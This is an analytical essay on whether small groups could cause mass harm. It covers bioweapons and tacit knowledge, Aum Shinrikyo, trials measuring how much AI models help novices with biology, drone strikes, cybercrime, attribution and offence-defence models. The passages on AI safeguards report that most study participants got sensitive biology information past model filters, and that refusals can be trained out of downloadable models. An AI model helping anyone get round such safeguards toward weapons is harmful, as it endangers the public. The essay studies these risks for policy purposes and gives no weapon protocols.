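Years without a disaster could help decide between the two hypotheses, but only once dangerous capabilities had spread. Suppose the yearly chance of devastation would then be 5 per cent in a vulnerable world and 0.1 per cent in a friendly one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after 20 years without a disaster, put the chance of living in the vulnerable one at about 27 per cent. But if hardly anyone had the capability during those years, she would have learned almost nothing, because a disaster would have been unlikely in either world.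 Much of the dispute over the historical record is about whether dangerous capabilities were widespread or rare in the past few decades.

Researchers could also look for earlier signs that small groups are gaining destructive power. If they are, the largest attacks should become more common relative to the small ones, and deaths per attacker should rise. Neither trend would prove that a black ball exists, but their continued absence as technology spreads would favour the sceptics. Clauset and Woodard report that the heavy-tailed pattern persisted for 40 years despite large changes in world politics.

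The link between skill and motive is easier to study. START also keeps a database that records the education and experience of individuals involved with unconventional weapons. Researchers could compare these people with others who have the same training to see how much rarer the wish to destroy is among those able to act on it. They would also need to know why plots failed. Abandoned plots support the sceptics if the plotters no longer wanted to kill anyone, but not if they gave up because their cultures kept dying. Governments hold much of this evidence in secret files on foiled plots.

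## Whether access to knowledge and tools gives the ability to attack

Several scholars who have studied biological weapons programmes think most plotters would fail in the laboratory, even with good instructions. If they are right, the number of people able to carry out a devastating attack will grow slowly, even as research papers, cheap equipment and AI advice spread. Otherwise, it could grow very fast, because knowledge is easy to copy. The question matters most for biology, because contagious diseases spread across borders.

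### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and by working with others, and that written instructions do not convey. For example, an experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but can't fully describe that feeling in a recipe. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge for biological weapons. The standard view had been that simpler techniques were steadily making such weapons easier to build. A US commission that held this view predicted in 2008 that by 2013 terrorists would attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one. No such attack happened, though one missed forecast is only weak evidence for Vogel's view.

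Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has developed the objection furthest. Her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* uses the history of the American and Soviet programmes to argue that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail. A later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. Although its staff were professionals with a superpower's funding, the factory took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions.

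According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, this knowledge is spread across people and organisations. A scientist may do something essential without noticing it, so a colleague can learn it only by working alongside her for a long time. A team also knows things that none of its members fully knows, and much of that disappears when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes learning harder still, because covert programmes usually organise themselves to avoid detection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that turning a germ into a weapon takes further stages, each requiring different skills, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the earlier work.

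Her evidence comes mainly from states, which wanted weapons they could make in bulk, store and rely on in a war. A small group might settle for much less. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and they warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. Both views could be correct. A Soviet factory's troubles show how hard an ambitious programme is, but they are weaker evidence about the simplest attack that could still kill many people.

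### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the main case of a private group that tried to overcome these difficulties. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his co-authors interviewed senior members in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

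The cult began its biological attacks in 1990 and, after a break, was trying again in 1993. Its targets included an airport, two American naval bases and the Japanese parliament. As far as Bleek could tell, the attacks harmed nobody. Cult members accidentally exposed themselves to their own biological agents without falling ill, and one nearly drowned in a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin.

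The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. It released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), or 21 according to Fox News, and injured more than 6,000.

The cult's biological weapons programme went wrong in several ways. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain. Even if it had, contamination, crude equipment and poor dispersal would probably have made an attack fail. The programme's head knew viruses but was working with bacteria, and Danzig said that such work needs "a hands-on feel". A trained chemist, by contrast, could largely follow a recipe.

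Other failures had more to do with how the cult was run. Its leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the plot secret but cut them off from skills they needed. According to CNAS, they also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on such episodes to argue for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, since even a small team that inspectors never found would lose time and material whenever it feared a visit.

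Sceptics can fairly say that if a rich, determined group with trained staff couldn't succeed with biological weapons, an angry individual is very unlikely to. William Rosenau noted in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) how little the cult achieved despite its money and dedicated staff. The 2001 anthrax letters are consistent with the sceptics' argument, if the FBI was right that the sender was a specialist with years of practice.

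In a summary that Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and his co-authors drew a less comforting lesson from the same history. They wrote that the cult's failures had preceded or accompanied its successes, so a failed attempt may be a warning. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette. Fox News quotes the study's rough estimate that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better, though nobody can say how much better with only one such programme to study.

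An expert adviser could have told Aum Shinrikyo that its biological work was failing, and perhaps why, but could not have given its members hands-on skill or made its leaders honest with Asahara. How much AI changes the danger depends partly on whether the cult's lack of knowledge mattered more than these other problems.

### What AI adds on a screen

An AI system with enough knowledge of microbiology could provide a group like Aum with expertise, so that it would not have to risk its secrecy by recruiting experts. Tests suggest that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, contain a good deal of this knowledge. On a test of practical virology problems, the best model available in early 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

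A tool can give correct answers without enabling a beginner to use them, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much more people can do on a task with the tool than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between the two conditions. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and worked in one condition only. Participants answered questions or solved computer problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

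Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The novices had an advantage in that comparison, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. This suggests that uplift could rise as people learn to use AI, even if the models stop improving. But the study involved no laboratory work. It measured the part of the work that is easiest to write down, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts overrate the importance of that part.

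### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site studied this question in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

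Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Their only training was in safety and some general AI skills, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

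The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of those steps. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly hinder people or substantially help them.

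How much such an effect matters depends on how likely an attack already is. In the earlier example with 0.8 expected successful attacks, the chance of at least one was 55 per cent. If AI made 1.4 times as many people able to attack, the chance would rise to about 67 per cent, and at 2.6 times it would be 88 per cent. But if the expected number were 0.0008, as it was when only one person in a million was able to attack, even a 2.6-fold increase would raise the chance to only about 0.2 per cent.

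The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Its planners had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Both the planners and the panel had overestimated the novices and how much AI would help them.

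Part of the result counts against the tacit-knowledge objection. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although this was thought to be hard to learn without a mentor. Five people in that group also completed all three central tasks. Those tasks were still far from an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

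### Why the models helped so little

The obvious explanation is that novices lacked practical skill, which text could not give them. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

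But the models also gave bad advice. Participants using AI asked for materials sooner than the others, yet they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently been wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of skill were therefore due to a lack of accurate information, which better models can supply.

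This weakens one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments against AI, that its instructions can contain critical errors which a beginner would fail to notice. That was a real obstacle with the models of mid-2025, but it shrinks as the errors become rarer. She also argues that even perfect instructions would not teach someone to work with their hands, or to adjust a procedure when the local water or equipment differs. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the quality of advice and did not put new novices in a laboratory, so their analysis does not weaken her second argument.

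Automation might reduce the manual skill a plotter needs, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for AI combined with automated laboratory tools. Danzig was already worried in 2011 that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology would help small groups. But a plotter would still have to build an automated laboratory or persuade the owner of one to run the work, and the owner could ask questions.

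People can also pass on practical skill. Kempkey and colleagues argue that online AI advice cannot teach what fighters learn in a war zone about using a weapon under real conditions and avoiding countermeasures. They cite reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. They write that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from conflict zones so far. They also expect physical barriers to limit how deadly AI-assisted attacks become, even where AI improves the planning.

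### Experts, companies and downloadable models

Both studies concern novices, but people who already have some of the relevant skills may gain more from AI. A trained biologist can judge whether an answer makes sense and test it in the laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to do the experiments. Aum's virologist, who was trained in the wrong speciality, is an example of someone with partial expertise. No trial of comparable size has measured how much AI would help people like him with laboratory work.

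The cases that companies catch may also involve skilled users. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the conversations, and Gounder stresses that it did so voluntarily. Scientists have many legitimate reasons to study dangerous organisms, so these five cases are weak evidence of how many people want to build a weapon.

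AI companies have taken precautions against this risk before the evidence is settled. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 notably improved participants' performance on tasks about acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's 2025 trials. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such company trials have been small, often with eight to ten people, and mostly test planning rather than laboratory work.

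Safeguards don't stop everyone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models. This shows how hard it is for a filter to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It doesn't show that the models would have helped with an openly stated plan to kill people, because the questions came from research tests.

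Safeguards on a company's own servers also lose much of their effect once a similar model is free to download. Users can run the downloaded model unobserved and often remove its refusals with further training. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and they are still only some months behind. If the gap is similar in biology, a company's filters can delay wide access to a new ability by only months. The models in the Active Site trial are now about a year and a half old, so downloadable models have very probably caught up with them.

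Biology could be an exception, because the lag describes general ability and developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training, though nobody has shown that all of them will. A delay of a few months is still useful if governments and companies use it for protective measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

### What would change each side's mind

Test scores alone are unlikely to settle the dispute. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far current evaluations are from estimating real danger. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists using AI can and cannot do in the laboratory, and a larger version of the Active Site trial would do the same with beginners. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly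 four times as many as the original.

The strongest evidence against the tacit-knowledge objection would be novices using current models completing the whole sequence far more often than novices with only the internet. A completion rate near the 40 per cent that Active Site's planners originally assumed would be hard to reconcile with the objection. It would be even harder to reconcile if the participants also had to set up the laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects beginners to fail.

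One trial in which AI advice failed to help novices would only partly reassure people who fear AI-assisted attacks, since they could reasonably reply that the next model will be better. They should change their minds if researchers repeated the trial over several generations of models and novices kept failing at the same rate even as the advice became almost always correct.

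## Whether attackers can strike from afar and stay hidden

An attacker with a working weapon still has to get it to his victims and, unless he is willing to die or go to prison, avoid being caught. Blum fears that new technology will let attackers do both from another country. Drones and computer crime are the best tests of this, because attackers using them have already struck from farther away and hidden better than anyone has with biological weapons.

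### Distance as a defence

The security scholar Patrick Porter (2014), in *It's Time to Abandon the Global Village Myth*, argues that although planes and messages cross the world faster than they used to, it has not become easier to attack a distant country, because defenders can make the journey harder even as technology improves. The pilots of September 11, 2001 relied on forward bases such as flight schools in Arizona rather than striking from Afghanistan, and Porter says America quickly shut those bases down. Police work, tighter borders and airport security then made the country harder to reach. Indonesia similarly took firmer control of ports, roads and railways, which pushed fighters from the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah into jungles and mountains.

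Porter concludes that projecting power over a distance has become more difficult. Much of his evidence concerns navies and invasions, such as the long-range missiles that would inflict heavy losses on either side in a western Pacific war. That evidence doesn't count against Blum, whose attackers want to kill people and don't need to hold territory. As Deudney argues, it may be getting harder to conquer an enemy and easier to hurt him. Porter's examples from terrorism are more relevant, and they suggest that distance protects a country as long as somebody is guarding the ways in.

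### The drone operations of June 2025

Eleven years later, two operations seemed to prove Porter wrong. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, 3,400 miles east of Ukraine. On 13 June, drones launched from inside Iran helped disable Iranian air defences just before Israeli warplanes arrived. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis, treats both attacks as a preview of what rebels, terrorists and even ordinary people might do with cheap drones and AI.

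State intelligence services carried out both attacks. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, prepared Operation Spiderweb for just over 18 months, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). It designed special drones, hid them in prefabricated houses that lorries carried into Russia, and bribed Russian customs agents. The people who built the drones did not know what they were for. Janes' *Activity analysis* reports that the attack on one of the five bases still failed because munitions exploded on the way. Forces News, citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the whole mission nearly went disastrously wrong.

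Ukrainian officials said they had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them. Satellite images showed damage to at least 12 aircraft, though clouds and the removal of wreckage may have hidden more.

The Mossad and the Israeli military prepared for even longer, at least three years, according to a former intelligence officer in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). About 70 commandos recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries took part in the first wave, armed with missiles as well as drones, according to ProPublica. Their handlers had repeatedly given agents lie-detector tests, and one team leader trained abroad for months. The Mossad used front companies, its contacts with smugglers, and lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying. FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) says the smuggled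 parts were enough for hundreds of quadcopters.

The cost is harder to establish. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports damage of up to $7 billion "at a fraction of the cost", which is too vague to show what the operation cost. If each Ukrainian drone cost $2,000, all 117 would have cost $234,000, or about one thirty-thousandth of the reported damage. But that total excludes a year and a half of work by an intelligence service, just as the price of Israel's quadcopters would exclude years of spying and recruitment.

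A small private group could probably afford the drones, but it could not have done the rest of either operation. Lorries carried the drones most of the way, so both operations still needed bases near their targets, much as the September 11 pilots did. Israel's drones mattered mainly because its air force followed them.

A group already living in the country it wanted to attack would not have to smuggle anything across a border. It could also choose a crowd or an electricity substation instead of a guarded air base. This danger is realistic, but the attackers would be much less remote than those Blum worries about, because they would buy, build and launch their drones within reach of the local police. To attack from a safe distance, they would need trustworthy people near the target, and organising such people is what took Ukraine and Israel so long.

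In August 2025, dissident guerrillas in Colombia brought down a police helicopter with a drone, and at least 12 officers died. In September, a drone launched by the Houthis in Yemen injured about 20 people in the Israeli resort of Eilat, roughly 1,000 miles away. Neither case is much like a few private individuals striking across an ocean, because the guerrillas were close to their target and the Houthis govern much of Yemen and receive weapons from Iran. Both attacks fit a narrower prediction in The New Atlantis, that drones will weaken governments most in places that are already fragile or at war.

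### Computer crime without borders

Distance is much less of an obstacle for computer criminals. In 2021, gangs extorted $602 million from about 1,800 victims by using ransomware to lock up their data until they paid, according to *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (Healey, 2026). Americans reported to the FBI that they lost $16.6 billion to online crime of all kinds in 2024, although much of that went to fraudsters who needed little or no hacking.

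Some of the attackers are young amateurs. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has worked on cyber policy at the White House, describes the groups Scattered Spider and Lapsus$ as mostly people in their teens or early twenties. Their methods were only moderately sophisticated, but they broke into Microsoft and several large casinos. These attacks are some of the best evidence for the moderate claim, because small groups are harming people at a distance and on a large scale, and governments have not been able to stop them.

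Hardly anyone has died from cyberattacks, however. King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to one patient's death, and there are few other well-documented cases. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* notes that there has been no "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack", despite persistent intrusions into Western infrastructure, particularly from Russia and China.

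One reason is that criminals want money, and killing people brings unwelcome attention. In 2021 the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and then said it had not meant to cause problems for society. After the attack, President Biden made ransomware a central topic of his summit with Vladimir Putin. Some states have better hackers than the gangs do, but they have reason to fear retaliation. Hackers also face a physical obstacle, because they can kill people only through something a computer controls, such as a power station or a hospital. Staff there can often switch to manual procedures, and engineers can repair the damage.

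Greed and fear of retaliation would not restrain somebody who wanted mass death, so the low death toll is weaker evidence about such a person than about ordinary criminals. He would still face the physical obstacle, which is serious. Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known program to have destroyed industrial equipment, and the American and Israeli governments probably built it. Healey, who thinks attackers generally have the advantage in computer security, agrees that they have difficulty achieving strategic effects against the best-defended targets.

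AI is making attackers faster. The fastest quarter of attackers in 2025, who used AI and other automation, stole data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. Healey also reports that the time between the first report of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned that attackers were much more likely to find new flaws and exploit them automatically, as Anthropic's Mythos model had shown. It expected this to burden defenders more than attackers, because installing fixes takes time.

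AI can also do work that used to require staff. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It said the group broke into only a few of them. If AI can replace most of a hacking team, a few people could attempt what only a larger organisation could do before. So far the evidence concerns the speed and number of attacks, and there is little sign that AI has made them deadlier. Using a company's AI also exposed the group to detection, because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. Hackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid that risk.

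### How often investigators find the attacker

Discussions of attribution often merge the questions of whether investigators can find the attacker at all, whether they can do so in time to prevent further harm, and whether the prospect of being found would have deterred him.

*The Sham of All Fears* (2013), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, summarises their study of how often investigators identify who carried out a terrorist attack. They wanted to know whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. No one has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they studied conventional ones, using the Global Terrorism Database. Their sample contained more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. The identification rate below for the least deadly attacks comes from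 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the other two rates come from *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press.

| Attacks | Share attributed |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, about 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| In the US or a major ally, 10 deaths or more | 97% (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press think the rate rises because governments try much harder after a deadly attack. They credit intercepted phone calls, informers, routine detective work and tips from allies more than laboratory science. Press adds that the United States had firmly tied the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

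The 97 per cent figure rests on only 37 attacks, so the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as about 86 per cent. Part of the pattern may also come from attackers claiming responsibility. Min's *Taking Responsibility* finds that extremist groups are more likely to claim attacks that kill many people, suicide attacks and attacks on democracies. Groups with limited aims, such as separatists, claim attacks more often than groups with sweeping, vague aims. A political movement or a blackmailer usually has to make a demand, which gives investigators a clue. Somebody who wants to destroy civilisation has no demand to make, so he may be harder to identify than most attackers in the database.

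The sample also covers a period when most terrorists had to be near their victims, where they left behind vehicles, witnesses and sometimes their own bodies. It includes no attacks with anything like Blum's robot. Some evidence suggests that drones can make investigations harder. In September 2025, reports of drones closed Copenhagen's airport for about four hours, and several weeks later the Danish police still could not say who had flown them. But nobody was hurt, and a deadly attack would presumably have led to a much larger search.

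### Whether large attacks give the attacker away

Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, argued similarly in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that hackers can easily stay anonymous when they attack targets of little value, but have a much harder time when the target is important. An attack on a well-protected system takes longer to prepare, involves more people and has to be tailored to that system, all of which can produce clues. The victim also has more reason to investigate and retaliate. If Lindsay is right, unknown attackers should commit many minor computer crimes but cause very few disasters, which is roughly what has happened.

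Healey's objection to Lindsay's 2025 book, *Age of Deception*, also applies to the earlier argument. Lindsay's cases mostly involve elite intelligence services attacking difficult targets. But millions of computers share the same flaws, so a simple program that copies itself can do enormous damage without its author studying any target. The Sobig worm of 2003 caused perhaps $37 billion in damage, and no court has convicted anyone of writing it.

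Large attacks are therefore easier to trace when causing more harm takes more work. More harm usually does take more work with bombs and attacks on power stations. It didn't with the Sobig worm, and it might not with a contagious disease, which would also spread without further effort from the person who released it.

### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters tested whether investigators could identify an attacker under favourable conditions. The victims included employees of American news organisations, two senators were among the targets, and the government put great effort into the investigation. The task force had roughly 25 to 30 full-time investigators, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators conducted 9,100 interviews and worked on six continents, according to the Harvard National Security Journal (2010).

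Investigators of the anthrax letters still spent years on the wrong man, the scientist Steven Hatfill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains how they eventually eliminated him as a suspect, and the government paid him a $5.8 million settlement. The FBI took seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins as the culprit, as CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) recounts, and he died before a jury could consider the evidence.

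The scientific evidence was useful, but the National Research Council found that it could not settle the case by itself. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the council did confirm the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax. The US Department of Justice replied that its case had always rested on the investigation as a whole. This fits Lieber and Press's view that attribution depends mostly on ordinary intelligence and police work, though the same work had also led investigators to wrongly suspect Hatfill.

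The FBI could at least start with a limited list of suspects, because few laboratories had the strain and investigators could trace every scientist with access to Ivins's supply. If thousands of people could make a pathogen from a published genetic sequence, there would be no such list. In *Article Review 25*, a review of Lieber and Press's study, Christine Leah (2013) notes that they rely on a similar advantage, since very few sources could supply a nuclear weapon. Attribution would therefore become harder for both kinds of weapon if more actors could make them.

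A biological attack may not look like an attack. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers. The truth began to emerge a year later, when the movement's leader accused some of his followers.

### Whether they find him in time

If an attacker plans to attack again, finding him can save lives even if the threat of punishment doesn't deter him. Suppose he continues until the police stop him, and they have the same chance of doing so after each attack. Raising that chance from 40 to 97 per cent cuts his average number of attacks from 2.5 to just over one. In 2013, the police found the two Boston Marathon bombers within four days. By then, the brothers had killed a policeman and were reportedly planning to attack New York.

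Catching an attacker quickly helps much less if the first attack does most of the damage. Arresting the person who released a contagious disease would not stop it from spreading, though he might tell doctors what he had made. Computer crime has a milder version of this problem. Healey reports that organisations took an average of 416 days to discover a breach in 2011, and that they discovered 61.6 per cent of incidents within 30 days in 2025. That is a large improvement, but detection is still far too slow to stop thieves who finish in 72 minutes, and investigators must still find out who was responsible after a breach is discovered.

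A government that wants to deter other governments can take longer to retaliate. Its enemies need to believe that it will retaliate, but for many purposes it matters little whether it does so after a week or a year.

### Whether being found deters

The basic theory of deterrence multiplies the punishment by the chance that it falls on the right person:

expected penalty = chance of correct attribution × penalty

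If an attacker would serve 20 years in prison if identified, the expected penalty is 8 years when the chance of attribution is 40 per cent and 19.4 years when it is 97 per cent.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), model a country that faces several possible attackers, receives unreliable evidence about who attacked it, and wants to punish only the guilty party. If one enemy becomes more aggressive, the country will suspect it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less fear of retaliation. In the model, some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence, but others can weaken it.

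To deter attacks, states must also punish the attackers they identify. In 2000, investigators quickly traced the ILOVEYOU worm to a student in the Philippines, but prosecutors dropped the case because the country had no suitable law. British and American police have arrested several alleged members of Scattered Spider. Ransomware gangs in Russia face much less risk of punishment, even when American prosecutors know their names. RUSI finds it unclear whether attempts at deterrence have made attacks on critical infrastructure rarer or less severe.

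For an attacker who accepts death, the penalty in the formula is close to zero, so a higher chance of attribution does little to deter him. The FBI published the names of the 19 September 11 hijackers within three days, but they had all died in the attacks. Identifying them still mattered because it linked the attacks to al-Qaeda and to the Taliban government that sheltered it. The Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and had lost power by the end of the year. An attacker who accepts death may still depend on people who fear it for money, materials or shelter.

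Lieber and Press apply this reasoning to governments. Few established terrorist groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one or two. When they wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could therefore expect the victim to work out where it came from, and would have as much reason to fear retaliation as if it had launched the weapon itself.

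This argument is persuasive about a deliberate decision by a national leader, but as Leah points out, it doesn't cover an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. Press also concedes that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if a government collapsed. Identifying one culprit may not establish whether a government was behind the attack. Estonia blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, but Russia denied it, and the only person convicted was an ethnic Russian citizen of Estonia.

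Helpers can be deterred only if they know what they are helping with. The workers who built Ukraine's drones and the drivers who carried Israel's weapons did not know. An attacker may also have no helpers. If the Justice Department was right that Ivins acted alone, there was no accomplice or sponsor to threaten, and he worked in a laboratory that belonged to the government he attacked.

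## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Punishment does little to deter an attacker who accepts death or expects to stay hidden, so people need a way to block the attack or limit the damage. Whether that is practical depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how the cost and difficulty of attacking compare with those of defending. This balance varies by weapon and over time. Blum expected attackers to have the advantage for a while after a new technology appears, but some optimists think defenders should usually have the head start.

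### Why defence might lead

Optimists point out that far more people want protection than want mass murder, so defenders can form much larger organisations and raise much more money. New technology is usually expensive and hard to use at first, so large organisations get it years before small groups do. By the time a small group can afford something dangerous, defenders may already have used the same knowledge to prepare.

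Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that the atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak, and that the companies behind the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 each employ thousands of people. The vaccine companies could recruit openly and ask experts anywhere for criticism, which a group planning mass murder cannot do.

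Clancy turns the argument into a simple model. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, while everyone else gets it T years later. A share s of capabilities is useful for defence and a share o for attack, and only small groups attack. Then:

defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

Suppose that equal shares of the stock suit defence and attack, the stock grows by 3 per cent a year and the lag is 20 years. The ratio of defence to attack is then 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8. If growth rises to 5 per cent, the ratio rises to about 2.7. Faster science therefore favours defence in this model, even though it also gives attackers new weapons sooner. The gain may not be enough, because if ten times as many capabilities suited attack as defence, the same increase in growth would raise the ratio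 only from 0.18 to 0.27.

The defenders' advantage shrinks as the lag shortens. At 3 per cent growth, a lag of five years gives a ratio of 1.16. A lag of three months, roughly the gap that Epoch AI estimated between the best closed and the best downloadable AI models in 2025, gives defenders a lead of less than 1 per cent. Capabilities would have to grow more than tenfold every year to restore the original ratio of 1.8 with a three-month lag.

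Clancy also considers what happens if AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio becomes:

s ÷ (o × [(1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T + x])

With the original figures, the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 if AI gives small groups half of those capabilities, and to 1.05 if it gives them nine-tenths. In the nine-tenths case, speeding up science hardly helps, because the ratio can never exceed 1.11 however fast science grows.

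The model measures how many capabilities there are, but not whether any of them stops a particular weapon. A hundred new defences against hackers would be no use against a contagious disease. The model also assumes that large organisations only defend, whereas Deudney worries most about the states that built the nuclear arsenals.

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. They give the example of a border wall. If the wall covers half the border, attackers can concentrate on the gap. Doubling the spending closes the gap, which makes the wall much more than twice as useful.

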